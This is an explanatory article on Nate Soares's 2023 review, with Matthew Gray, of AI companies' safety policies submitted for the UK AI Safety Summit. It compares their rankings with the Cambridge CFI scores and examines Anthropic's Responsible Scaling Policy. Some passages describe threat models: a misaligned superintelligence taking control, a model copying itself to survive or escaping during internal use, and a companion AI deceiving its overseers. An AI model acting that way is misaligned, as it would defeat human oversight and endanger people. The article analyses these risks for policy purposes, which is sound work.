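# Nate Soares's 2023 review of AI companies' safety policies for the UK AI Safety Summit

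## What did the UK government ask AI companies for, and who reviewed the answers?

Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government asked leading AI developers to describe, under nine headings, how they keep their most capable systems safe. The companies published their answers on 27 October 2023. On 31 October, the day before the summit opened, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have warned for years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, published a review of these policies. He judged every policy inadequate but ranked six of the companies, and he argued that governments should set up independent assessments of the risk rather than take the companies' word for it.

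### The request and the nine areas

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, made the request in September 2023, according to the UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. It says six companies published their answers that day: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. At least one of them, Anthropic, had already replied privately, in a letter dated 5 October that included the text of its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). A seventh company, Inflection, which was building a personal AI companion, joined late. All seven answers are now on the web page that accompanies the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which describes what a good policy might contain.

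The government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. It said that publication would show how companies were carrying out promises they had already made, and would let them learn from each other's safety practices. The request also served one of the summit objectives that the government listed for the UK Parliament, which was to work out what measures individual organisations should take.

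Many of the companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 to work on six of the nine areas, from evaluations to research on risks. The UK added capability scaling, misuse and training data. The right-hand column of the table shows how many practices the government suggested in each area.

| Area | What the government asked about | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | How the company decides, ahead of time, which dangers would make it add safeguards or pause | 7 |
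| Model evaluations and red teaming | How it tests models for dangerous abilities, including by having testers attack them | 4 |
| Model reporting and information sharing | What it tells governments, users and other developers about its models | 3 |
| Security controls including securing model weights | How it stops thieves and disloyal staff from taking the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 8 |
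| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | How outsiders can report flaws they find | 3 |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | How people can tell that AI made a text or picture, for instance by a watermark | 3 |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | What safety research it does and shares | 4 |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | How it spots and blocks people who use its models to do harm | 6 |
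| Data input controls and audits | How it checks training data for material that could make a model more dangerous | 4 |

Some of the 42 practices are demanding. On scaling, the UK government suggested that companies define their danger thresholds precisely enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested that companies prepare to halt training if a model crossed a threshold before the agreed safeguards were ready. On evaluations, it wanted independent testers to have enough time and access to versions of a model without its safety features. Other practices, such as conducting research to advance AI safety, are loose enough that almost any company could claim to follow them.

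The requests were voluntary, and a company that skipped a practice or answered in generalities faced no penalty. The government wrote that it was not mandating any particular combination of policies. It described its paper as a potential menu, left companies to judge which practices applied to them, and conceded that some might prove technically infeasible or undesirable. It had shown the companies the paper before publishing it.

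The answers vary a good deal and mix existing practice with plans. In *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, OpenAI (2023) reported that outside testers had checked before release whether GPT-4 would help with weapons and cyberattacks, that it paid between $200 and $20,000 for reports of security flaws, and that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. It also set itself the goal of working out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people.

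### One scaling policy in force, another promised

Only Anthropic had a finished policy on capability scaling, the first of the nine areas. Version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September. A responsible scaling policy, or RSP, is a company's public commitment not to train or release more capable models until it has safeguards to match their dangers. Anthropic credited the framework to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities.

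Anthropic limited its version to catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. It considered both that people might misuse a model, for example to make a biological weapon, and that a model might act on its own in ways nobody intended.

The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic based loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. For each level, it describes the capabilities that put a model there and two sets of safeguards, one for having the model at all, since it could be stolen or escape during internal use, and one for letting people use it.

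An ASL-1 model, such as a program that only plays chess or a language model from 2018, poses no real risk of catastrophe. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of danger. It might give instructions for a bioweapon, but they would be too unreliable to be useful or would add nothing that a search engine couldn't supply. Anthropic classed its own Claude 2 as ASL-2 and thought that rival models probably belonged there too. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows low-level autonomy. It meets the autonomy condition if it succeeds at half of a list of tasks that it would need to copy itself and survive without human help. Testers must also count what a model could do after further work costing up to 1% of what its training cost, so that a cheap upgrade can't take it past the threshold unnoticed.

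Once a model reaches ASL-3, Anthropic must have security good enough that criminals are unlikely to steal the weights and even a state would have to spend heavily to do so. It may not release the model until expert red teaming finds no risk of catastrophe. If it becomes able to build stronger models before it can meet such requirements, it must pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, part of its answer to the UK, Anthropic argued that this arrangement gives it a business reason to solve safety problems, because it must solve them to keep scaling. It hoped that competitors would adopt the same rule.

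Anthropic's policy had a large gap because it did not define ASL-4. The company promised only to do so before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It argued that nobody could sensibly write rules for systems so unlike existing ones, and compared the process to building an aeroplane while flying it. That is a reasonable excuse, but it meant that a reader in October 2023 could check Anthropic's commitments for the next generation of models and almost nothing for the smarter-than-human systems that worry Soares most.

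OpenAI had not yet written its counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI announced a new team, led by the computer scientist Aleksander Madry, whose tasks included writing a Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP). OpenAI said it avoided the word "scaling" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it much bigger. Anthropic's definition of scaling already included algorithmic improvements, so the difference was mostly in name. OpenAI and Microsoft did have a joint board that approved the release of models above a certain capability and had reviewed GPT-4, but the board had no say over what to train. OpenAI (2023) published the policy on 18 December, seven weeks after Soares's post, under a new name, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

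The other companies were no further along. In October 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-reviewers noted that Google DeepMind was still preparing its policy and that Microsoft had pointed to OpenAI's unfinished one. Comparing the companies on scaling therefore meant comparing Anthropic's published policy with other companies' intentions. Such policies later became common. METR counted twelve companies that had one in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

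### Soares, MIRI and the making of the post

The government published the companies' answers without grading them, but outsiders soon did. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the six companies against the government's 42 practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, written for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Later, *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared Anthropic's RSP with the government's guidance on scaling. Both reviews used the government's list as their standard, whereas Soares asked whether the policies were adequate to a danger he considers very great.

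Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, believe that smarter-than-human AI built by anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, a case they later made at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that because developers train these systems on vast amounts of data instead of designing them part by part, developers can't precisely choose a system's goals or check afterwards what they are. A system far more capable than people, with goals even somewhat different from theirs, would have reason to take control of the resources people live on, and its makers would not get a second try. In his October post for MIRI, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Soares therefore called any technical work that brings such AI closer an unacceptable risk and named an indefinite pause as the main goal. Many AI researchers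 think the danger is much smaller. A reader who agrees with them can still use Soares's comparisons between companies, but has less reason to accept that every company failed.

Soares had taken part in two similar exercises before. In the first, Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, wrote up a challenge from Yudkowsky to Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan. Soares helped edit the write-up and endorsed its main points. OpenAI had recently published its own plan. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with its central idea, using relatively unaligned AI to help align AI, but they praised the company for stating it. They thought that writing a plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where others can find the inconsistencies.

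MIRI had only an impression that the two companies had done little strategic thinking, and readers complained that it had not checked this with them before publishing. One commenter doubted that either company had done so little, and thought it more likely that they had no agreed or written view. Bensinger replied that critics should feel free to consult a company but should not have to, because requiring it would discourage criticism. He offered to publicise any correction from staff at the two companies.

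The second exercise began when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent Soares a draft of the company's essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is generally smarter than people). Soares commented on it passage by passage, often with approval. He later published the comments alongside Altman's changes, and added blunter versions of many because he suspected that his politeness had hidden how deeply he disagreed. In the draft, OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and dangers of releasing its models shifted. Soares found this vague and asked for more detail. In the final text, Altman specified only that the change would be to OpenAI's plans for continuous deployment, its practice of releasing gradually stronger models.

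In the October post, Soares wrote that he had looked at the policies "on a skim" and filled some of the gaps with what he knew of the companies. Matthew Gray, whose judgement on the subject Soares respected, read them more closely. Gray contributed a short description of each company and his own ranking, and persuaded Soares to change one placement in his.

Bensinger then edited the text heavily. Soares also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, under his username So8res (2023), where he explained that Bensinger had assembled the piece and occasionally rephrased or extended the draft, with a "shallow-but-not-deep thumbs up" from Soares. The forum version differs slightly from MIRI's. For instance, only the forum version includes Soares's concession that OpenAI might overtake Anthropic once it had a real RDP. The main verdicts are clearly Soares's own, but particular adjectives may be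 Bensinger's, so the exact wording is not a reliable guide to Soares's views.

Neither man reviewed Inflection for the post, because the company had joined too late. Gray read its answer anyway and commented on the forum within the hour. He thought Inflection said the right things about red teaming and security, but he worried about its product, a companion meant to help people grow emotionally over years or even decades. It seemed to him that an AI that reasons about human psychology and how to change what people think and do would be unusually likely to deceive its overseers. He found no sign in the answer that Inflection had considered this.

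## What did Soares think of the requests, and what did he want governments to do?

In his post for MIRI, Soares called most of the nine requests "fine asks" but thought they fell far short of what the danger required. He complained that some things were "glaringly missing", such as independent risk assessments. He cared mainly about whether a request would help stop smarter-than-human AI from wiping out humanity. Someone more worried about fraud or fake videos would value several of the requests more highly.

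### Six requests he could accept

He most favored requests that would let governments see what the industry is doing. He thought model reporting and information sharing were "clearly good". He also liked labels for AI-generated material, especially if governments built the capacity to track down violators. He cared less about the labels than about the ability to know who is building AI and to check that they take basic precautions. A government would need the same ability to enforce a pause. He considered monitoring for misuse reasonable and "nice to have", but doubted that it would do much to reduce the risk of extinction.

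Soares had little to say about reporting vulnerabilities, except that it doesn't hurt. He thought checking training data for dangerous material was fine but minor, and doubted it would matter for long. He didn't explain why, but one possible reason is that a capable enough model could work out what the checkers had removed.

Soares considered evaluations and red teaming at least harmless. If researchers already knew how to align powerful AI, he wrote, red teaming would be a central part of the technical work. He thinks they mostly don't, so he valued such tests mainly because alarming results might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown is necessary, and because testing might slow the race a little. He also remarked that companies would need to evaluate more than foundation models, the large general models on which developers build their products. A reader of the copy he posted on LessWrong,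 a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked what he meant. He could have meant other kinds of model, whole companies, or a model together with the extra training and tools that people add to it.

### Giving the weights away

Soares approved of the request that companies protect model weights from theft, but he wanted it made explicit that they must also eventually stop releasing weights openly for anyone to download and modify. He wrote that open release beyond a certain level of capability "effectively guarantees human extinction", and he thought AI might reach that level in a few decades or within a year. Nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, so governments would have to act before AI reaches that level, without knowing exactly where it is.

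He also argued that publishing weights and algorithmic ideas was already doing more harm than good in 2023. Each release lets more groups build advanced AI, which makes it harder to get them all to slow down. If a company later discovers something dangerous and keeps it secret, others can still use its earlier papers to get most of the way to the same discovery. A habit of sharing everything also discourages researchers from thinking about where their results might lead.

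Soares didn't weigh these drawbacks against the benefits of openness, such as letting outsiders study a model directly, so his case against present-day releases is incomplete. His claim about future releases depends less on his pessimism. Anthropic's RSP already required the company to protect the weights of an ASL-3 model from criminals. People who accept the reason for that rule should also oppose posting those weights online, whatever they think about AI acting on its own.

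### Fixing problems as they appear

Soares disliked the wording of the request for research, which was to identify and address "emerging risks". People had long been philosophising about the risks of AI, and he thought more of it would mostly add noise. The phrase about addressing risks made him picture a company that watches its language models for risky behaviour, fixes whatever turns up and carries on. He thought anyone who paid careful attention would probably eventually conclude instead that present methods can't safely produce AI far smarter than people, and that developers need very different methods, with workings that people can understand. He would have preferred a request to prioritise technical alignment research, because that leaves more room for researchers to find that a whole approach must be abandoned.

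This relies heavily on one phrase. The government's loosely worded suggestion of research to advance AI safety also covers alignment research, including research with unwelcome results. Soares did say he was criticising the request, not necessarily the answers. Gray thought OpenAI had answered it surprisingly well. The company had admitted that its current alignment techniques, such as training models on people's feedback, would fail for superintelligence because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

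### Scaling only for a reason

Soares rejected the premise that any company could scale AI capabilities responsibly in 2023. He was still glad that companies had begun to write down conditions under which they would pause, as a first step towards not advancing at all.

An RSP lets a company keep scaling until it finds a danger that its safeguards can't yet handle. Soares wanted the opposite default, in which developers don't scale further unless they really need to, and say in advance what would count as needing to. If a company's tests so far have found nothing alarming, an RSP lets it train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. Soares's rule would not, because a clean test result doesn't mean the company needs the new model. He called the existing arrangement, in which even the most conscientious companies give only vague conditions for stopping, "a clear recipe for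 disaster", though a more dignified one than reckless scaling by companies that never admit the problem.

The rule's effect then depends on the conditions, which Soares left blank, writing only "[X]". Companies would probably propose "a rival is about to overtake us", and accepting that would permit much the same race as before. A company could more defensibly say that it needed a stronger model for a particular piece of safety research, but outsiders would struggle to check this. Since Soares's real aim was an indefinite pause, he would presumably have accepted very few conditions.

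### Would Anthropic's policy ever make it stop?

One LessWrong reader endorsed the passage as a shift in the burden of proof, meaning that developers would have to show that a system is safe instead of others having to show that it is dangerous. That is close to Soares's proposal but weaker, because a developer could still build any model it can show to be safe, whether or not it needs one.

In the discussion of Anthropic's RSP, one reader praised its concrete commitments, and a critic replied by quoting Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka argued that the RSP only required Anthropic to put certain safeguards in place before scaling further. He said Anthropic was confident it could do this, so the policy named no discovery about a model that would actually make the company stop. The critic added that for ASL-4, which Anthropic had yet to define, the company had promised only to publish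 a definition and a plan. It could keep that promise with a post saying it would use an improved version of its existing training method and tighten its security. The critic said a concrete commitment would name an open alignment problem that the company had to solve and a way to verify the solution.

In a comment on another post about RSPs, Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, used invented tests to illustrate what he wanted. If a model scored above 20 on one test for deception, the company would stop scaling until the model scored below 10 on a second, more conservative test. He also noted that Anthropic had left itself a way out of its commitments in case a less careful competitor was about to win the race. He thought Anthropic was right to admit this, but that the exception meant companies couldn't solve the problem of racing without governments.

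A defender of the RSP replied to the critic that such policies are conditional pauses by design, so a company that gets its safeguards ready in time never has to pause. The defender agreed with Anthropic that nobody could write all the rules in advance, but conceded that the ASL-4 part was an IOU and expected a controversy, when the time came, over whether Anthropic had got it right. By the end, the two agreed on what Anthropic had promised. The defender was happy to call it a concrete commitment, but the critic thought the phrase would mislead people.

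Habryka was probably too dismissive of the safeguards. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive reported that several teams had needed to hire much faster to have "a reasonable chance" of finishing the ASL-3 measures in time. He also expected the company to need research breakthroughs before an ASL-3 model could pass the expert red teaming required for release. Amodei had an interest in making the policy sound demanding, but Habryka also cited a prediction market that put the chance of Anthropic pausing for at least a month at 35%, and he softened a little because of it. However, a pause of this kind ends as soon as the safeguards are ready, and Soares wanted one that might last for decades.

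The critic worried more about what would happen if governments used RSPs as the model for regulation. Companies might then be free to keep scaling until auditors found clear signs of danger and proved the safeguards inadequate. Other high-risk industries put the burden of proof on the company. A drug company, for instance, has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. The defender agreed that developers should probably bear the burden of proof but thought the idea was circular, since they may have to build a larger model to gather evidence that it is safe, and the rule would forbid building it without that evidence.

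How vicious the circle is depends on how much proof a regulator demands. A strict regulator might require a company to rule out the possibility that thieves will steal its weights and someone will later find a way to make the stolen model catastrophically dangerous. Nobody knows how to do that, so the requirement would amount to an immediate ban. Soares would welcome the ban, but someone who wants development to continue under supervision needs a standard that a careful company could meet.

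Amodei addressed the same worry about regulation in his speech, though he didn't mention Soares and wasn't replying to him. He described RSPs as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He hoped governments would turn the best parts of each company's policy into testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight. He also expected that at ASL-4 Anthropic would probably have to make an "affirmative case" that a model is safe, based on a detailed understanding of its internal workings. That would place the burden of proof on the developer, but only from that level up. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of RSPs, argued similarly in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even preliminary policies made a pause more likely, but that voluntary ones couldn't replace regulation. Both sides wanted governments to intervene, and disagreed mainly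 about whether companies should keep scaling in the meantime.

### Five priorities for governments

Soares thought it useful to ask companies for their policies but much less important than five other steps, which he listed off the top of his head:

1. Set thresholds for the computing power that AI companies use, and more generally for the capabilities of their systems.
2. Centralise and monitor the chips.
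3. Halt the development of better chips indefinitely.
4. Set up independent risk assessments.
5. Have a well-developed plan for what to do at the brink.

He said almost nothing about the three measures on computing power and chips. They make sense for someone who wants a pause, because chips are physical objects that a government can count, while an idea for a better algorithm can spread by email. But Soares acknowledged, by quoting OpenAI, that better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips. A limit on computing power alone would therefore grow weaker every year. He gave no numbers for the thresholds and didn't discuss the downsides of halting improvements in chips.

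Soares explained the plan for the brink with a scenario in which tests begin to show danger and the leading companies announce that they can't safely go on, but small research groups are not far behind. If only the leaders stop, the others soon catch up. Soares didn't expect the companies to solve the problems quickly, though they might. He wanted governments to plan for the possibility that nobody can fix the dangers until long after the technology has become cheap and widespread. An RSP can't do this, because it binds only the company that wrote it. One LessWrong reader suggested that governments should also start agreeing on what to do if a developer or an AI goes rogue, or if an AI falls into the wrong hands.

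### The actuaries and the premium

Soares's most original proposal was a panel of independent actuaries, specialists who estimate the likelihood and cost of losses for insurers. The panel would estimate the danger that each leading AI company poses. It would leave out the benefits the company promises, such as cures for diseases, so that they couldn't obscure the size of the risk. Soares wanted actuaries who could appreciate the risk of extinction and would count humanity's whole future among the things that could be lost. Governments would use the estimates to decide whether to let a company continue at all.

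In theory, he added, the panel could instead set an "insurance premium" for each company. Because insurance can't pay out after everyone has died, the company would pay the premium directly to the people of the world, as compensation for the risk it imposes on them. A company that made its work safer would pay less, and one that couldn't afford the premium would have to stop. In a footnote, he argued that some of the money should in a sense be held back for people who might live in the future, because otherwise people alive today would have a selfish reason to accept a small payment now in exchange for a gamble with everyone else's future.

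An example with illustrative figures, which are not Soares's, shows the scale. If a company's work has a 1% chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 80 million deaths a year. At $1 million per life, which is far less than US regulators assume, the premium is $80 trillion a year, or $10,000 for every person on Earth. No company could pay that, as the world economy produced only a little over $100 trillion in 2023. If the yearly chance is instead one in a million, the premium falls to $8 billion, or about $1 per person, which a large technology company could pay as an ordinary business expense.

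No one knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. Actuaries can price car insurance using records of millions of crashes, but they have no past cases of AI causing human extinction to work from. Engineers can estimate the risk of a rare nuclear accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody has comparable figures for the ways an AI system might escape control. Experts disagree enormously about the probability of disaster, so the panel's estimate would depend largely on who chose its members. Soares's wish for actuaries who appreciate the existential risk makes this worse, because sceptics would say he had chosen people who would agree with him.

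He answered that the alternative is to take the companies' word for it. Every company will say it is being careful enough, and he thought that companies' actual behavior and its consequences matter, not what they write to governments. That is a good argument for independent assessment, even if the assessors can't produce a number precise enough to set a premium. They could still examine a company's conduct, explain where its safety case is weak and say which companies are taking the greater risks. Gray, who had found little in the written answers that he could meaningfully evaluate, said the experience made him very interested in the proposal. Others also looked to older industries for a model. For example, *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) proposed replacing the core of the RSP framework with established risk management methods.

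### Why alignment research is not on the list

Soares would have liked the UK to ask companies for alignment research, but he left funding it off his list of recommendations for governments because he doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether the research was making progress. He recommended investing in other routes instead, such as enhancing human intelligence or emulating a whole human brain on a computer. He also considered making developers prove that they understand how their models work before scaling further. But he thought regulators would find such a rule hard to apply, and he didn't want it if it got in the way of a complete and lasting halt.

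Soares's doubt that outsiders can judge progress in alignment research is also a problem for the actuaries he proposes. They would have to judge that progress to lower a company's premium because its safety work had succeeded. They could more easily find that a company had failed to show its work was safe. The panel would therefore be better at stopping companies than at setting a fair price for letting them continue, which would suit Soares but not a government that hoped to do both.

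## How were the companies ranked, and why do the rankings differ?

Soares gave all six companies an F, although some got "a much higher F grade than others". His post for MIRI applied two standards. No company met the higher one, "basic sanity / minimal adequacy", because every policy implied imposing huge and unnecessary risks on civilisation. To meet the lower one, a company only had to pay lip service to many of the right ideals and priorities. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI did so, and that Microsoft either came close or just met it, perhaps because of its ties to OpenAI. DeepMind failed, and he described its policy as "low-content corporate platitudes". He didn't apply the lower standard to Amazon or Meta by name, but he ranked both below the others, so they presumably failed too.

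Soares never said what a passing policy would contain. Since he wanted an indefinite pause, a company could probably have passed only by promising to stop working towards smarter-than-human AI. None was likely to do that, so the F mostly reflects his view of the whole industry. His ranking is more useful for comparing the companies.

### Three orders

The post compares Soares's ranking with Gray's and with the order from the CFI scores. In the table, > means better, >> means much better and ≈ means about equal, but nobody defined how large a difference >> requires.

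| Reviewer | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Soares | Anthropic > OpenAI >> DeepMind > Microsoft >> Amazon >> Meta |
| Gray | OpenAI ≈ Anthropic >> DeepMind >> Microsoft > Amazon >> Meta |
| CFI review | Anthropic >> DeepMind ≈ Microsoft ≈ OpenAI >> Amazon >> Meta |

All the reviewers ranked Meta last, Amazon second to last, and Anthropic first or tied for first. Meta ranked last in large part because it releases model weights openly. Soares thinks such releases will eventually be fatal. The CFI reviewers were only checking answers against the government's list of practices, but 14 of those practices, a third of the total, cover security and misuse, and a company that releases its weights openly can't follow many of them.

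The reviewers disagreed mainly about OpenAI. Soares ranked it just behind Anthropic for a fairly weak reason, which was that Anthropic's RSP seemed to him to take the possibility of ASL-4 more seriously. Anthropic hadn't yet defined that level, and he acknowledged that he might have missed some seriousness on OpenAI's part. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the MIRI post says Anthropic is "followed closely" by OpenAI on MIRI's website, but the forum copy leaves out "closely".

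Gray called the two about equal. He thought the comparison would depend mostly on how OpenAI's promised policy turned out, and Soares agreed on that point. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, the critic who had quoted Habryka argued that ranking the companies was mostly a distraction when the whole approach looked insufficient.

Gray had studied Anthropic's policy closely and had reservations about it. *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, which he wrote under his username, praised two commitments as more than lip service. Anthropic would manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and it would make one person responsible for keeping the promises and reporting on them every quarter. But he pointed out that testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, not that it lacks one. Anthropic also wouldn't know which AI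 Safety Level (ASL) a new model belonged to until it had tested it. It might therefore build an ASL-3 model while its security was only good enough for ASL-2, and thieves might steal the model before the company had improved its security.

A commenter replied that Anthropic had built a margin into its tests to give early warning. Gray thought margins helped, but that some model would still be the first to cross the line, and he wanted this to happen in a lab that already had the stronger security. He also worried that the policy might work well for the move to ASL-3, gain everyone's confidence, and then fail at ASL-4. Overall, he considered it "a move towards adequacy". He therefore had less reason than most to put Anthropic ahead merely for having published an RSP.

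### How the Cambridge reviewers counted

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues instead scored the answers against the government's 42 practices. The fifteen reviewers included academics, forecasters, experts on AI regulation and specialists in language-model security. A company got 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it maybe met and 0 for each it failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. The reviewers also published their spreadsheet so that anyone who disagreed with a score could change it and see the effect on the totals.

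The reviewers reported the results as percentages. The table below converts these to points, assuming they gave only whole points, and adds the corresponding letter grades from their scale.

| Company | Score | Points | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Training data: it seems to have thought the question was only about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Scaling: its policy was still in preparation |
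| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Scaling: it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Scaling: it had promised a policy but not published it |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Information sharing: it made no commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Securing model weights and preventing misuse |

OpenAI placed fourth, one point behind DeepMind and Microsoft. If the reviewers had changed one "maybe" to "meets", OpenAI would have tied with them, and two such changes would have put it second on its own. Many of the practices are loosely worded, so another fifteen reviewers could easily have ranked these three companies differently. A more important difference is that the CFI review shows no real gap between OpenAI and DeepMind, while Soares and Gray saw a large one.

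The percentages are also easy to misread. The reviewers wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of the practices, but a company could get points for practices it only maybe met. Anthropic could have reached 69 points with 34 clear passes and one "maybe", or with 27 clear passes and 15 "maybes", so it clearly met between 64% and 81% of the practices. Scores also depend heavily on the standard used. Under the tougher standard in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a company that adopted all the leading practices of its peers would score only 54%.

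### Following the list or having a good policy

The CFI reviewers compared each policy with the government's list, whereas Soares and Gray cared about whether the policy was any good. A policy can match the list without being good. For example, the CFI reviewers singled out scaling as an area where Anthropic did particularly well, but IAPS later recommended that Anthropic define risk thresholds that others could verify.

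The CFI scale weighted every practice equally, so an area counted for more if the government happened to write more practices for it. Security, with eight practices, was worth up to 16 points, scaling up to 14, and research on risks only up to 8. Anthropic led DeepMind and Microsoft by 6 points, less than the total available for scaling, so its whole lead may be due to having published its RSP before the others had finished theirs.

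This way of counting put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Gray had admired the company's frankness about alignment. He thought its four-year deadline for solving the problem "wildly unrealistic", but he wanted more companies to publish plans that could turn out to be wrong. The CFI reviewers also called OpenAI's safety research excellent, but research counted only half as much as security, where they found OpenAI slightly weaker than the others. All six companies met the loosely worded practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, so meeting it did not set OpenAI apart.

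On the other hand, checking a list item by item reveals omissions that a reader forming a general impression will probably miss. Neither Soares nor Gray mentioned that Anthropic had misunderstood the question about training data. The CFI reviewers also found practices that no company followed, such as inviting outsiders to assess its training data and preparing for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. A government deciding what to ask for next would learn more from these findings than from six F grades.

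### Was OpenAI underrated?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, reviewed the same policies at length in a LessWrong post on 5 December 2023, according to GreaterWrong (2023), an alternative site for reading that forum. He summed up Soares's comments on the government's requests as "mostly good things, better than nothing, obviously not enough", and called Soares "the world's toughest crowd". He thought OpenAI's policies were clearly second-best, by a substantial margin, but didn't accept Gray's view that they were as good as Anthropic's.

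Mowshowitz also complained that a set of grades, which he attributed to the UK government, underrated OpenAI, though he thought the order was otherwise right. The government hadn't graded anyone, so he almost certainly meant the CFI scores, which put OpenAI fourth. He can't have meant Soares's ranking, because Soares also put OpenAI second, as he did. A commenter on his review objected that every company had received 2 out of 2 for doing safety research, even though some were far better at it than others. Those scores match what the CFI reviewers reported.

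He guessed that the CFI reviewers had looked at individual points while he and the others judged each policy as a whole. That is true, but the CFI reviewers also scored what the companies had written, while Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for what it had done, such as spending more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it. He liked that OpenAI's written policy focused on catastrophic risks, but was quite hard on it because it contained no numbers, didn't specify what would trigger which response and committed the company to nothing. Soares had also drawn on more than the text. Putting OpenAI second makes sense if past conduct counts, but the CFI result is easier to defend if only the text does.

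Soares, Gray and Mowshowitz all ranked OpenAI in the top two, but their rankings weren't independent. Soares and Gray had discussed the policies, and Mowshowitz had read their post. All three also worry mainly about AI catastrophes, so they were likely to favour a company that talks about them openly.

### How DeepMind overtook Microsoft

In an earlier draft, Soares ranked Microsoft above DeepMind because DeepMind seemed to him to be turning the discussion towards short-term worries about bias, and Microsoft seemed, on a skim, to be using less "smoke and mirrors". Gray disagreed because he thought DeepMind's answers were at least as good as Microsoft's in all nine areas.

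Gray conceded that DeepMind often just cited Google's long experience, including its work on bias, and asked readers to trust it. But he didn't think the company was using bias to avoid the larger dangers. When DeepMind described what could go wrong with a model, it mentioned misaligned or biased behaviour and then immediately a model that helps someone assemble a bioweapon. Microsoft never mentioned biological or nuclear risks, or catastrophes of any kind. Gray concluded that DeepMind was considering whether its product could help someone to kill, while Microsoft mainly wanted to obey the law and keep hackers out of its servers.

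He had a different complaint about DeepMind. When the government asked about monitoring for misuse, the company described using records from AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, to add up the benefits to researchers. It didn't say whether it checked for people using the system to design harmful proteins. Gray thought it was fair to weigh benefits against risks, but objected to answering a question about risks by describing benefits.

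Soares was persuaded and moved DeepMind slightly above Microsoft. Yet the post still places Microsoft at or near the lip-service standard and DeepMind below it, which suggests the opposite order. The more likely explanation is that Soares changed the ranking and left the older paragraph as it was. He may instead have thought that DeepMind had the better policy overall and that Microsoft was better at naming the right priorities, but Gray's evidence was that DeepMind named a catastrophic danger and Microsoft didn't.

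Mowshowitz had mixed feelings about DeepMind as well. He liked its plan to predict a model's capabilities before training, watch for unexpectedly strong performance during training, and apply safeguards if necessary. But the company didn't describe the safeguards or say exactly what would trigger them, and he thought it was concerned entirely with misuse by people. Gray's bioweapon example also involves misuse, so it fits this view. It shows that DeepMind was thinking about catastrophes, though not necessarily about an AI causing one by itself, which is what worries Soares most.

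### Good at security, or good at safe deployment

Gray noticed that the policies covered both security, which includes stopping outsiders from stealing the weights, and safe deployment, which means not releasing a model that goes rogue or helps a customer do something catastrophic. These take different skills, and he found different companies credible on each.

Soares thought Anthropic believed in evals and responsible scaling, but that its security was mostly an aspiration because it lacked the older companies' decades of experience. He thought OpenAI believed in alignment research and was decent on security, and that DeepMind believed in scientific progress and took security seriously. He described Microsoft as an experienced technology company that was "along for the ride with OpenAI" and would rather run the data centre than set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves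 itself. In his view, Amazon wanted to sell products, and its detailed answers about security drew on what it had already done. He thought Meta believed in open source, and said it disputed the government's premises at several points.

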